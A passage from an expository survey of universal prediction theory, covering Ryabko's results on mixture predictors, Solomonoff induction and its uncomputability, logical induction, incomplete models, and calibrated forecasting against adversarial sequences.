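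The class of all coins fails the test. A coin with bias $\theta$ gives probability 1 to the event "the long-run share of wet days is exactly $\theta$", and every other coin gives that event probability 0. To learn all the coins, a forecaster would have to give positive probability to this event for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The events don't overlap, so at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have positive probability, but there are uncountably many biases. Laplace's rule gives each of these events probability 0, so its $v_t$ stays at 1 on every coin, even though its forecasts for the next day converge to the true bias.

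Ryabko derives from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that $v_t$ always converges to either 0 or 1, so partial success is also impossible. Most of his results use average divergence instead. Laplace's rule succeeds by that standard because its regret is at most $\ln(n+1)$.

### Three problems about one class

The three people with different beliefs about Markov chains, from the first section, face three different problems. Ryabko states them for an arbitrary class:

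- In the realizable problem, a member of the class generates the data, and the forecaster must learn its probabilities.
- In what he later calls the middle case, any process may generate the data, but at least one member of the class predicts it successfully. The forecaster must then succeed too.
- In the agnostic problem, any process may generate the data, and the forecaster's long-run average loss must not exceed that of any member.

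The middle case covers the weather with guaranteed rain on square-numbered days, but the realizable problem doesn't. No Markov chain generates this weather, because a chain's probabilities depend only on the weather of the last few days, which isn't enough to determine whether the current day's number is a square. But the fair coin, a Markov chain whose probabilities don't depend on past days at all, predicts this weather successfully by the standard of average divergence.

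Under total variation, the three problems have the same solutions. Suppose a forecaster learns every member of the class. If some member succeeds on the actual data, then every event that is possible in the data is also possible under that member, and therefore under the forecaster's distribution, so the forecaster succeeds too. If no member succeeds, they all have the maximum loss, so the forecaster can't do worse.

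Under average divergence this reasoning fails, and Ryabko proves that all three problems differ. His first example has one member for every possible weather record. Until the first mismatch, the member's weather matches its record on day $n$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. After that, each day's weather is a fair coin toss. The chance of no mismatch in the first $n$ days is $1/(n+1)$, so a mismatch eventually occurs under every member, and from then on a forecast of 1/2 is exactly right. Forecasting 1/2 every day therefore solves the realizable problem. But if the actual weather is exactly one of these records, the member built on that record has a total loss of only $\ln(n+1)$ after $n$ days, so it succeeds. Since every possible record has such a member, the middle case requires a forecaster that succeeds on every sequence, and none exists.

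The second example replaces $n/(n+1)$ with 2/3. Each member now loses $\ln\frac32\approx0.405$ a day on its own record, so no member succeeds on its own record. Forecasting 1/2 therefore solves the middle case. The agnostic problem has no solution, because it requires a loss of at most 0.405 a day on every sequence, and every forecaster loses at least 0.693 a day on some sequence.

### If any forecaster works, a countable mixture does

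The main theorem of the 2009 paper shows that if any forecaster solves the realizable problem for a class, then some mixture over countably many members of the class solves it too. The search for a forecaster can therefore be limited to such mixtures. The theorem holds under both standards and for every class, including those on which nobody knows how to define a sensible integral.

The proof starts with a forecaster $\rho$ that works and imitates it using members of the class. For average divergence, fix a number of days $n$. For each member $\mu$, let $T_\mu$ be the set of $n$-day sequences to which $\mu$ gives at least $1/n$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives. The sequences outside $T_\mu$ have a total $\mu$-probability of at most $1/n$, so when $n$ is large, a sequence drawn from $\mu$ is very likely to be in $T_\mu$.

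We now choose members one at a time, each time taking the one whose set adds the most $\rho$-probability not yet covered. The additions never increase and can't sum to more than 1, so the $j$-th is at most $1/j$. After $j$ choices, the uncovered part of any member's set therefore has $\rho$-probability below $1/j$.

The proof mixes the chosen members with weights proportional to $1/j^2$. On any sequence that the $j$-th choice covers, the mixture's loss exceeds that of $\rho$ by at most about $2\ln j+\ln n$. Since $\rho$ succeeds on $\mu$, a set of sequences that keeps a substantial $\mu$-probability can't have a $\rho$-probability that shrinks exponentially with $n$. The number of choices needed to cover nearly everything that $\mu$ produces therefore grows more slowly than exponentially, so its logarithm, divided by $n$, goes to zero. The proof repeats this for every $n$ and mixes the results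 with weights proportional to $1/n^2$, which adds about $2\ln n$ to the loss. A further small component limits the loss on the sequences left over. Each $n$ uses finitely many members, so the whole mixture uses countably many.

For the coins, we can write down such a mixture by giving a positive weight to every rational bias. Suppose the true bias is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$, which is irrational and so not in the mixture. The coin with bias 0.7 has only 0.00012 more loss per day than the true coin, or 1.2 more over 10,000 days. The mixture's excess loss is at most this plus $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the 0.7 coin. Over a longer record, a fraction closer to the true bias gives a better bound, and the mixture's average excess loss per day goes to zero.

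The choice of weights can affect the mixture's loss. Suppose predictor $k$ assigns probability 1 to $k$ dry days followed by rain forever, and the weather is an endless drought. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the mixture forecasts rain with probability $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ dry days, and its total loss is $\ln n$. With weights $2^{-k}$, it forecasts rain with probability 1/2 every day. After 1,000 dry days, the total losses are 6.9 with the first weights and 692 with the second. Under total variation, the choice of positive weights makes no difference, because it doesn't affect which events have positive probability under the mixture.

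The theorem doesn't help anyone find the mixture, since the construction starts from a working forecaster. It also doesn't establish whether such a forecaster exists. Ryabko gives a partial test for existence, based on the sum $S$ from Shtarkov's argument, which adds up the largest probability that any member of the class gives to each $n$-day sequence. If $S$ grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$, as it does for the coins, where it is at most $n+1$, a forecaster exists. If $S$ grows exponentially, a forecaster may or may not exist. The class of all sequences has $S=2^n$ and no forecaster. The class of sequences that are dry from some day on also has $S=2^n$, since any $n$-day record can come before a permanent drought, but this class is countable and a mixture predicts it easily. No test based only on $n$-day records can distinguish these two classes.

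### Finite memory and stationary processes

For five classes, the table shows whether some forecaster solves each problem. Total variation needs only one column because the three problems coincide.

| Class | Total variation | Average divergence, realizable | Average divergence, middle case | Average divergence, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any countable list | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All biased coins | no | yes | yes | yes |
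| All finite-memory processes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All stationary processes | no | yes | no | no |
| All single sequences | no | no | no | no |

The agnostic solution for finite-memory processes is a mixture over all chains with rational probabilities. On any sequence, the log losses of the earlier coins with biases 0.7071 and 0.7 differ by 0.010 on a wet day and 0.024 on a dry day, so their average losses differ by at most 0.024 a day. Choosing a fraction closer to 0.7071 makes this gap as small as we like. In the long run, the mixture's average loss is therefore no higher than the rational chain's, which is at most slightly higher than the irrational chain's. This argument assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from.

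The same mixture solves the realizable problem for stationary processes. Forecasts based on a longer memory are at least as good on average, and for a stationary process the benefit of adding still more memory eventually dies away. A chain with a long enough memory therefore comes as close as we like to the true process. How long is long enough depends on the process, and no rate of convergence holds for all of them. (B. Ryabko, a different author, proved this in 1988.)

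This argument requires the data to be stationary. When they aren't, stationary predictors can still do surprisingly well. Given any weather record, a process can replay it from the beginning, each day continuing with probability 2/3 and otherwise starting again. If the process has been running forever, it is stationary, because restarts are equally likely on every date. On weather that matches the record, its forecasts lose about 0.405 a day. Every record has such a predictor, but every forecaster loses at least 0.693 a day on some record, so the agnostic problem has no solution. In Ryabko's version, a restart also produces a special third symbol.

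Ryabko's 2020 book strengthens this result by making restarts rarer the longer the replay has run. On reaching day $j$ of the record, the process continues with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$, and it still restarts often enough to be stationary. The probability of being at the start on a given day and then replaying $n$ days without a restart is about $0.61/n^2$, so the loss on the record is at most $2\ln n+0.5$. After 1,000 days this bound is 14.3, whereas any forecaster loses at least 693 on its worst record. Every sequence therefore has a stationary predictor whose average loss on it goes to zero, and even the middle case has no solution.

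Ryabko had conjectured that the middle case could be solved for processes driven by a Markov chain with countably many states. The replay process is driven by such a chain, whose state is the current position in the record, so the new construction also refutes that conjecture.

### When the best possible error is above zero

In some classes, part of the weather is arbitrary. For instance, we may have a good model for days that follow rain and none for other days. No forecaster's average divergence then goes to zero on every member, but some forecasters still do much better than others. A forecaster's worst-case error is its long-run average divergence on the member where that average is largest. The class's best worst-case error is the lowest value of this error that forecasters can reach or approach.

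*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves that some mixture over countably many members of the class always attains the best worst-case error. More strongly, for any forecaster $\rho$ there is a mixture whose long-run average error is no larger than $\rho$'s on any member of the class. The 2009 construction guarantees only twice the best worst-case error, because it treats each chosen member as merely about as good as $\rho$. The new proof also sorts sequences by how much better the member does on them than $\rho$.

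In one of Ryabko's examples, the class contains every sequence in which one third of days are wet in the long run, each as a predictor that is certain of its own sequence. The best worst-case error is 0.637 a day, which a coin with bias 1/3 attains, but that coin isn't in the class. Surprisingly, a mixture of countably many members also attains it, though each is certain of a different sequence. For example, there are 30,045,015 possible 30-day records with 10 wet days. A mixture that gives equal weight to one member for each has a loss of $\ln(30{,}045{,}015)\approx17.2$ on any such record, while the coin's loss is 19.1. On longer records, both losses approach 0.637 a day. Ryabko builds mixtures like this for records of 2, 4, 8, 16 days and so on, allowing for records whose share of wet days is only near 1/3, and then mixes them all together.

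A later version of the theorem, in Ryabko's book, bounds the extra loss at every step $n$. For any class and any forecaster, there is a mixture whose expected total loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most $8\ln n$ plus smaller terms, on every member of the class. This is impressive for such a general result, but the bound is loose for simple classes. At $n = 1{,}000$, $8\ln n$ is 55, while the leading term in the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator's regret on coins is 3.5.

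No constant could replace the logarithm for all classes. One example compares a mixture over the sequences that are dry from some day on with a forecaster who always says 1/2. As $n$ grows, nearly all of the mixture's starting weight belongs to sequences that are already permanently dry. The rest must be divided among all $2^n$ records of $n+1$ days that end in rain, so on some of them the mixture falls further and further behind the forecaster. This gap may grow extremely slowly, and it is an open question where the best bound for all classes lies between that slow growth and $8\ln n$.

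### When every mixture falls short

In the middle case, too, if any forecaster solves the problem, a mixture over countably many members of the class also does. Ryabko conjectured in 2010, and proved in 2016, that this is not true of the agnostic problem. For some classes, there is a forecaster whose average regret goes to zero on all data, but every mixture over the class, including those that use integrals, has regret that grows in proportion to time.

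The counterexample again uses sequences in which one third of days are wet, and adds snow as a possible outcome. Each sequence has its own predictor, which gives rain a probability of 1/3 and dry weather 2/3 as long as the weather has followed that sequence exactly. After the first departure, it gives snow a probability of 1 forever. Each predictor therefore loses 0.637 a day on its own sequence. A forecaster that ignores the class and always gives rain a probability of 1/3 does just as well on all of these sequences, and adding a component that predicts permanent snow covers the remaining cases.

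In a mixture over the class, only the predictors whose sequences match the record of rain and dry weather so far have given that record any probability. The mixture's probability for the record is therefore the coin's probability multiplied by the total starting weight of the matching predictors. After $n$ days, the starting weight of the whole class is divided among about $e^{0.637n}$ typical records, so on most sequences the mixture has a loss of 0.637 a day from the coin and another 0.637 a day from the shrinking weight. The total of 1.27 is worse than the 1.10 a day that comes from giving each of the three kinds of weather a probability of 1/3.

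This doesn't contradict the basic bound for mixtures, because the class is uncountable and a mixture can't give every predictor a positive weight. It is also consistent with the theorem for the realizable problem. If one of these predictors generates the weather, the weather soon departs from that predictor's sequence, and the permanent snow that follows is easy to forecast. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the predictors fail for the same reason as mixtures. Each predictor gives its own sequence so little probability that, once combining them adds a further penalty, a forecaster does better by ignoring the predictors altogether.

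He therefore recommends choosing a class large enough to contain the process that generates the data, even if the best worst-case error is then above zero, rather than using a smaller class as a set of rivals. This works well in the snow example. If we add the sequences themselves to the class, the 2016 theorem guarantees a mixture that loses only 0.637 a day on them.

The recommendation is less convincing when we don't know which parts of the weather to leave arbitrary. If we add every possible sequence of wet and dry days, the best worst-case error for that weather rises to 0.693 a day, which a forecaster can achieve by giving a probability of 1/2 every day. The counterexample is also highly artificial, and mixtures solve the agnostic problem for the useful class of all finite-memory processes. Ryabko gives no general test for whether a class is safe to use as a set of rivals, and lists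 finding one as an open problem.

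## Competing with every computable predictor

Ryabko recommends a class large enough to contain whatever process generates the data. One candidate is the class of all computable predictors. A predictor is *computable* if some program can calculate its probability of rain tomorrow from the record so far, to any accuracy we ask for. Steady, Pattern, Laplace's rule and context tree weighting are all computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs, and a mixture can give every computable predictor a positive weight. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed mixtures of this kind in 1964.

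### Weights from program length

Each program is a string of bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of $L$ bits gets the weight $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so the weights can't add up to more than 1. If the shortest program for a predictor has $K$ bits, the mixture inequality implies that the regret to that predictor is at most $K\ln 2$, on every sequence and for any number of days. For a 100-bit program, this bound is 69.3.

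The rivals include the forecasters from earlier sections. If context tree weighting takes a 2,000-bit program, for example, then the mixture's log loss never exceeds that of context tree weighting by more than 1,386. Every guarantee for context tree weighting therefore also holds for the mixture, with 1,386 added.

If a computable process generates the weather, we can also limit how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. Write $q_t$ for the true probability of rain on day $t$, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for the process. The mixture's expected log loss exceeds that of the true process by at most $K\ln 2$. This excess is the expected sum of the daily KL divergences between the two forecasts, and by Pinsker's inequality each day's divergence is at least $2(p_t-q_t)^2$. Dividing by 2 gives

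$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(p_t-q_t)^2\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

For a 100-bit process, the right-hand side is 34.7, and the sum on the left covers all days, without end. On average, the forecast differs from the true probability by 0.1 or more on at most 3,466 days, and by 0.5 or more on at most 139 days. Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, it is the main justification for using the mixture on long sequences that have short descriptions.

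The theorem doesn't limit when the errors come. Suppose rain depends on a fair coin for a million days and then falls every day. A short program describes this process, but after a million days the mixture still gives most of its weight to the coin tosses continuing forever, so its first forecasts after the change are badly wrong. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* therefore bounds the errors still to come. Roughly, it replaces $K$ with the length of the shortest program that computes the process given the record so far, plus a correction for the complexity of the record's length.

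The bound also holds only on average over the sequences the process might produce. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes forecasting with the single computable process that best explains the record, instead of the mixture. With this method, the expected total stays bounded, and the actual total is finite on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness for the true process.

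### Programs that never answer

To compute the mixture, we would need a list of all the programs that work as predictors. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general procedure can identify them all. Solomonoff avoided this problem by leaving the faulty programs in, an approach Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970.

Take a *universal machine*, one that can run any program, and feed it an endless stream of coin tosses. It prints outcomes as it goes. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the sequence $x$:

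$$M(x)=\sum_{s}2^{-|s|},$$

where the sum covers every input $s$ that makes the machine print $x$ when no shorter beginning of $s$ does, and $|s|$ is the number of bits in $s$. Sometimes the machine prints $x$ and then nothing more. The probabilities of "$x$ then rain" and "$x$ then dry" can therefore add up to less than $M(x)$, which makes $M$ a *semimeasure* instead of a probability distribution. We can approximate $M(x)$ by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. The total found so far never falls, and it approaches $M(x)$ from below, so $M$ is *lower semicomputable*.

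A theorem in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) connects this machine to the earlier mixtures. The semimeasures that come from feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly the mixtures, with computable weights, over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include all the computable processes. The error bound still holds because $M$ gives each sequence at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that the true process gives it.

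### The choice of machine

The length $K$ depends on the machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine increases each $K$ by at most the length of the translator. This result is called the *invariance theorem*. With a 1,000-bit translator, the log-loss bound rises by at most 693 and the squared-error bound by at most 347, regardless of the process or the length of the record.

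A constant of that size can still matter a lot. We can build a universal machine that acts as a fair coin unless its input begins with 1,000 zeros. If it does, the machine runs the rest of the input as the original machine would. Its mixture starts with nearly all its weight on the fair coin. After 990 wet days in a row, its forecast is still within 0.001 of 1/2. By then the total squared error is about 247, which is within the theorem's bound.

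The theory so far does not rule out this machine. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. An argument for a "natural" machine might settle the choice, but it would have to rest on something other than the error bound, because that bound holds for all universal machines.

Many advocates regard the weights as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Sterkenburg is sceptical because the proof requires every process to have positive weight but doesn't rely on simple ones having more. He adds that we could produce the same family of mixtures by feeding the machines random bits from many sources other than a fair coin, and the neat link between probability and program length would then disappear. Since the weights must add up to at most 1, any mixture must favour some programs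 over others, but the theory leaves the choice of programs open.

### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal forecasting method should be computable and should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

The proof uses a sequence from the first section, on which it rains whenever the forecaster gives rain a probability below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. If the forecaster is computable, so is this sequence, because a program can run the forecaster and apply that rule to each forecast. A predictor that is certain of this sequence is therefore in the class and has no loss, while the forecaster loses at least 0.693 a day. The predictor's program is just the forecaster's program with a few instructions added.

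Solomonoff's mixture can match every computable predictor only because it isn't computable itself. Its defenders reply that it is close to computable, since we can approximate $M(x)$ from below. $M$ also belongs to the class of semimeasures that it mixes, so that class does have a universal member.

But a forecaster has to state a forecast, which is the ratio of $M(x\text{ then rain})$ to $M(x)$. As the computation runs, the estimates of both numbers rise, and their ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg's shorter proof is a second version of Putnam's argument. If such a program existed, we could use it to construct a sequence in which it rains every day until the program confirms that the forecast for rain has passed 1/2, the next day is dry, and the cycle repeats forever. The confirmation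 always comes, because unbroken rain from any day on is a computable pattern, which the mixture would learn. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture should learn it too, yet the mixture gives rain more than an even chance before each of the infinitely many dry days.

The forecasts are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but we can't tell how close the latest guess is. To use such a forecast, we would have to stop the program at some point and take its latest guess. If a computable rule tells us when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable forecaster, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody can carry out the procedure. Enlarging the class to all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because the same argument then shows that no limit-computable forecaster can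 compete with the whole class.

The mixture might still be universal in two senses. First, it converges to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg points out that a plain mixture over the computable processes is enough for this, and it gives real probabilities instead of a semimeasure. But this sense of universality also requires assuming that nature is computable. Second, the mixture might do as well as any method people could use, whatever nature is like. This is true if those methods are the computable ones, but then people couldn't use the mixture, because it isn't computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

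Solomonoff suggested treating the mixture as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose the machine to suit it, and that every approximation loses the universal guarantee. He applies this to recent work that likens the simplicity bias of neural networks to Solomonoff's. He thinks it is more useful to ask which data a network's particular bias suits. The philosopher Sven Neth raised a related dilemma in 2023. Defenders of the theory answer the objection that the mixture is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and they answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different mixtures eventually converge. They can't give both answers, because the approximations needn't converge.

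The error bound is still useful for shorter lists. For example, the list could contain all programs of up to 20 bits, each limited to a million steps of computing a day, with a forecast of 1/2 used for any program that doesn't answer in time. There are at most about a million of these programs, because their weights can't add up to more than 1. The mixture over them is computable and has a regret of at most $K\ln 2$ to each. The mixture takes far longer to run than any program on the list, so the predictor that defeats it is too slow to be on the list.

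### Prices for logical sentences

Time limits are also central to *logical induction*, which forecasts the truth of mathematical statements. For example, computation alone could settle whether the $10^{100}$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7, but it would take more computing than anyone has. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such statements. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone certain of the sum should already be certain of the digit.

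*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one, stated in terms of a market. Each day a *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proved sentences. The forecaster gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

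A *trader* is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy gives how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some power of $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular time limit isn't crucial to the definition.

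Because many sentences remain unproved, we value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the proofs published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above. A forecaster is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

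For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than \$50. From then on every share is certain to pay, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit and the forecaster fails the test. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents cost \$5. If a proof appears that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least \$10, even if it never becomes clear which one.

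### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor in four steps.

The algorithm first lists the traders by pairing every program with every possible time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit, that trader makes no trade that day. Every entry therefore produces a result, which avoids the problem that made Solomonoff's list impossible to compute.

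Second, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. For a budget of $b$ dollars, it scales down each day's trades so that the trader can't end up more than $b$ dollars in debt under any assignment still consistent with the proofs. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm includes a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

Third, it adds all the copies together into one large trader. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets the weight $2^{-k-b}$, and trader $k$ starts on day $k$. The combined losses can't exceed

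$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

dollars. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the large trader would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and the other copies lose at most \$2 in total.

Fourth, it looks for prices at which the large trader can't profit. If each price is raised by the number of shares the large trader would buy at the current prices, or lowered by the number it would sell, and the result is kept between 0 and 1, then the new prices depend continuously on the old ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices doesn't change under this adjustment. At those prices, the large trader buys only sentences that already cost \$1 and sells only those that cost nothing, and neither trade can make money.

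If one trader buys $0.7-p$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, another buys $0.1-p$, and the first has twice the weight, their weighted trades cancel at $p=0.5$. This price is the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.1.

A program can't always find the exact fixed point, so it tries lists of fractions as prices until one limits the large trader's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. The total gain is then below \$1, and no trader on the list exploits the market. The weights also limit each trader's profit. For example, trader 10 with a budget of \$1 can never make more than $3\times2^{11}=6{,}144$ dollars.

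Putnam's argument also applies to logical inductors. A sentence can state that its own price on a given day is below 1/2. On a series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach 1/2, so it does no better than a coin toss. If a program could compute the prices in polynomial time, it could also compute which of these sentences are true, and a trader could use it to exploit the market. So a logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time and, like the mixture over programs with a time limit, must be slower than its rivals.

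### Calibration, but no timetable

Take a series of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let $p_n$ be the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if not. To check the calibration of prices between $a$ and $b$, give sentence $i$ a weight $w_i$ that is 0 when $p_i$ is outside this range and rises steadily to 1 over a small margin inside each end. If the weights add up to infinity, consider the weighted share of true sentences:

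$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if this share converges as $n$ grows, its limit lies between $a$ and $b$. If it doesn't converge, it comes arbitrarily close to some value between $a$ and $b$ infinitely often.

In the second case, the record can be very poor. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one digit of $\pi$ that nobody can predict. A probability of 1/2 is sensible for every sentence, but at the end of each block, more than 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the record looks badly calibrated.

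A stronger result holds when feedback arrives in time. Suppose we give weight only to sentences spaced far enough apart that a program can decide whether each is true in time proportional to the date of the next. Then the weighted average of $p_i-y_i$ goes to zero, even if the share of true sentences never converges.

These results don't bound how long we have to wait, and no program can compute such a bound for every provable sentence. Suppose we could compute, for each level below 1, such as 0.99, a deadline by which the price of any provable sentence would pass that level for good. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence always misses one, because it converges to something below 1. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computer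 programs. The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If we replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Trying every combination of whole-cent prices for 20 sentences would take about $10^{40}$ trials. If the list of traders runs in order of program length, a trader with a 100-bit program may not start until about day $10^{30}$.

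In the limit, a logical inductor does at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture $M$. If the language includes a symbol for each day's weather, and no axiom mentions these symbols, then the limiting prices of statements about them define a distribution over weather records. This distribution gives every record at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that $M$ gives it, but no such fraction exists with the two distributions swapped. However, the limiting prices, like Solomonoff's forecasts, are only limit-computable.

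### Models that describe part of the weather

The previous section considered weather that is partly arbitrary, where even the best forecaster's worst-case error is above zero. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a market to learn the part that isn't arbitrary. Suppose every even-numbered day has the same weather as the day before, while the odd-numbered days follow no known rule. An *incomplete model* is the set of all processes that fit a partial description like this. The set must be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two processes in it is also in it.

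Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true process. In the example, the forecast probability that the two days of a pair will match goes to 1, both for the next pair and for pairs any fixed number of days ahead. This holds even if the odd-numbered days depend on the forecasts.

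In the proof, gamblers bet against the forecaster. Each bet has zero expected profit if the forecast is right. When a forecast lies outside a model's convex set, some bet makes a profit on average under every process in the set. For example, if the forecast gives a matching pair a probability of 0.8, a gambler can pay 80 cents for a bet that returns \$1 on a match, and is certain to gain 20 cents. A fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces guarantees that there are forecasts at which all the gamblers together make no net profit, so each gambler's profit is limited. If the limit for this gambler is \$100, the forecast can be 0.8 or lower for at most 500 pairs.

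When only the next day is forecast, the example resembles V'yugin and Trunov's seasonal predictors, which count only at certain times. Incomplete models can also restrict the probabilities themselves. With three possible outcomes, a model might specify only that each has a probability of at least 0.1 every day. This holds for any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

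Kosoy measures convergence with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, which can give less weight to differences in the remote future. This is a weaker standard than total variation, which Blackwell and Dubins used for complete models. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation the forecaster would need. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the odd-numbered days unless another model on the list describes them.

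## Calibrated forecasts for any sequence of outcomes

Unlike almost every guarantee so far, calibration doesn't depend on a list of predictors, processes or models, because it compares the stated probabilities only with the outcomes. We can therefore ask whether a forecaster can be calibrated on every possible weather record. This question grew out of a theorem that Dawid published in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* in 1982.

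### Why Bayesians expect to be calibrated

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities all come from one distribution over weather records, updated by Bayes' rule, and we check its forecasts on a chosen set of days. Whether a day is included may depend on anything the forecaster knows the evening before, including the forecast itself, but not on that day's weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that, if the set contains infinitely many days, the difference between the share of wet days in it so far and the average forecast for those days shrinks to zero. If we check only the days with a forecast near 30%, this is ordinary calibration.

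The proof treats each day's error, $y_t-p_t$, as the result of a bet. By the forecaster's own distribution the bet is fair, so the error has an expected value of zero, and its variance is at most 1/4. Divide the error on the $k$th checked day by $k$. However many days we check, the variances of these scaled errors add up to at most

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{4}+\tfrac1{9}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx0.41.$$

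A sum of fair bets whose total variance is bounded converges with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

Dawid thought this theorem was a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that they believe the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and that for ten years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Most people would start adding a few degrees to their forecasts. But under the forecaster's distribution, the next day's maximum still has an even chance of exceeding the forecast, because the forecast already takes the whole record into account. To correct the forecasts, the forecaster would have to abandon the distribution. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their distributions as tentatively as they would a statistical model, even though this breaks the Bayesian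 rules.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane was less troubled, because the rules require only that beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day satisfies them, and nobody expects that person to be right. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem is about a limit, so no finite record can contradict it.

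Dawid saw one possible way to resolve the conflict, a distribution whose forecasts would be calibrated on every sequence. He doubted that such a distribution existed but did not rule it out.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecaster can be calibrated for every sequence of outcomes if the outcomes can depend on the forecasts. Suppose the true chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, it could be 0.5 higher than any forecast up to 0.5, and 0.5 lower than any other forecast. If the forecaster keeps using a forecast of 0.3, it rains on about 80% of those days, and every other forecast used repeatedly is also off by about 0.5.

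Dawid's comment on Oakes's note gave a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. All the days with a given forecast then have the same weather, so the misses never cancel, and the total calibration error is at least half the number of days. If Steady always forecasts 0.7, it never rains, and the calibration error is 0.7 per day.

### Hiding the forecast

Producing Dawid's sequence requires knowing which side of 1/2 each day's forecast is on. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) prevents anyone from knowing this in advance by having the forecaster choose each forecast at random. For example, the forecaster might state 0.7 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. The paper proves that such a forecaster can make its expected average calibration error arbitrarily small over a long enough record, whatever the weather.

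In the literature, an opponent called the rainmaker chooses the weather. The rainmaker may know the forecasting method and all past weather and forecasts, and therefore the probability of each possible forecast for today. But the rainmaker must choose today's weather without seeing which forecast was randomly drawn. A rainmaker who could see the draw first could again use Dawid's sequence to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

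This condition is harmless when forecasting rain, since the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. It matters more when forecasting a bank run, because depositors may read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money.

Many people found the theorem hard to believe. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

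### A proof by changing the order of moves

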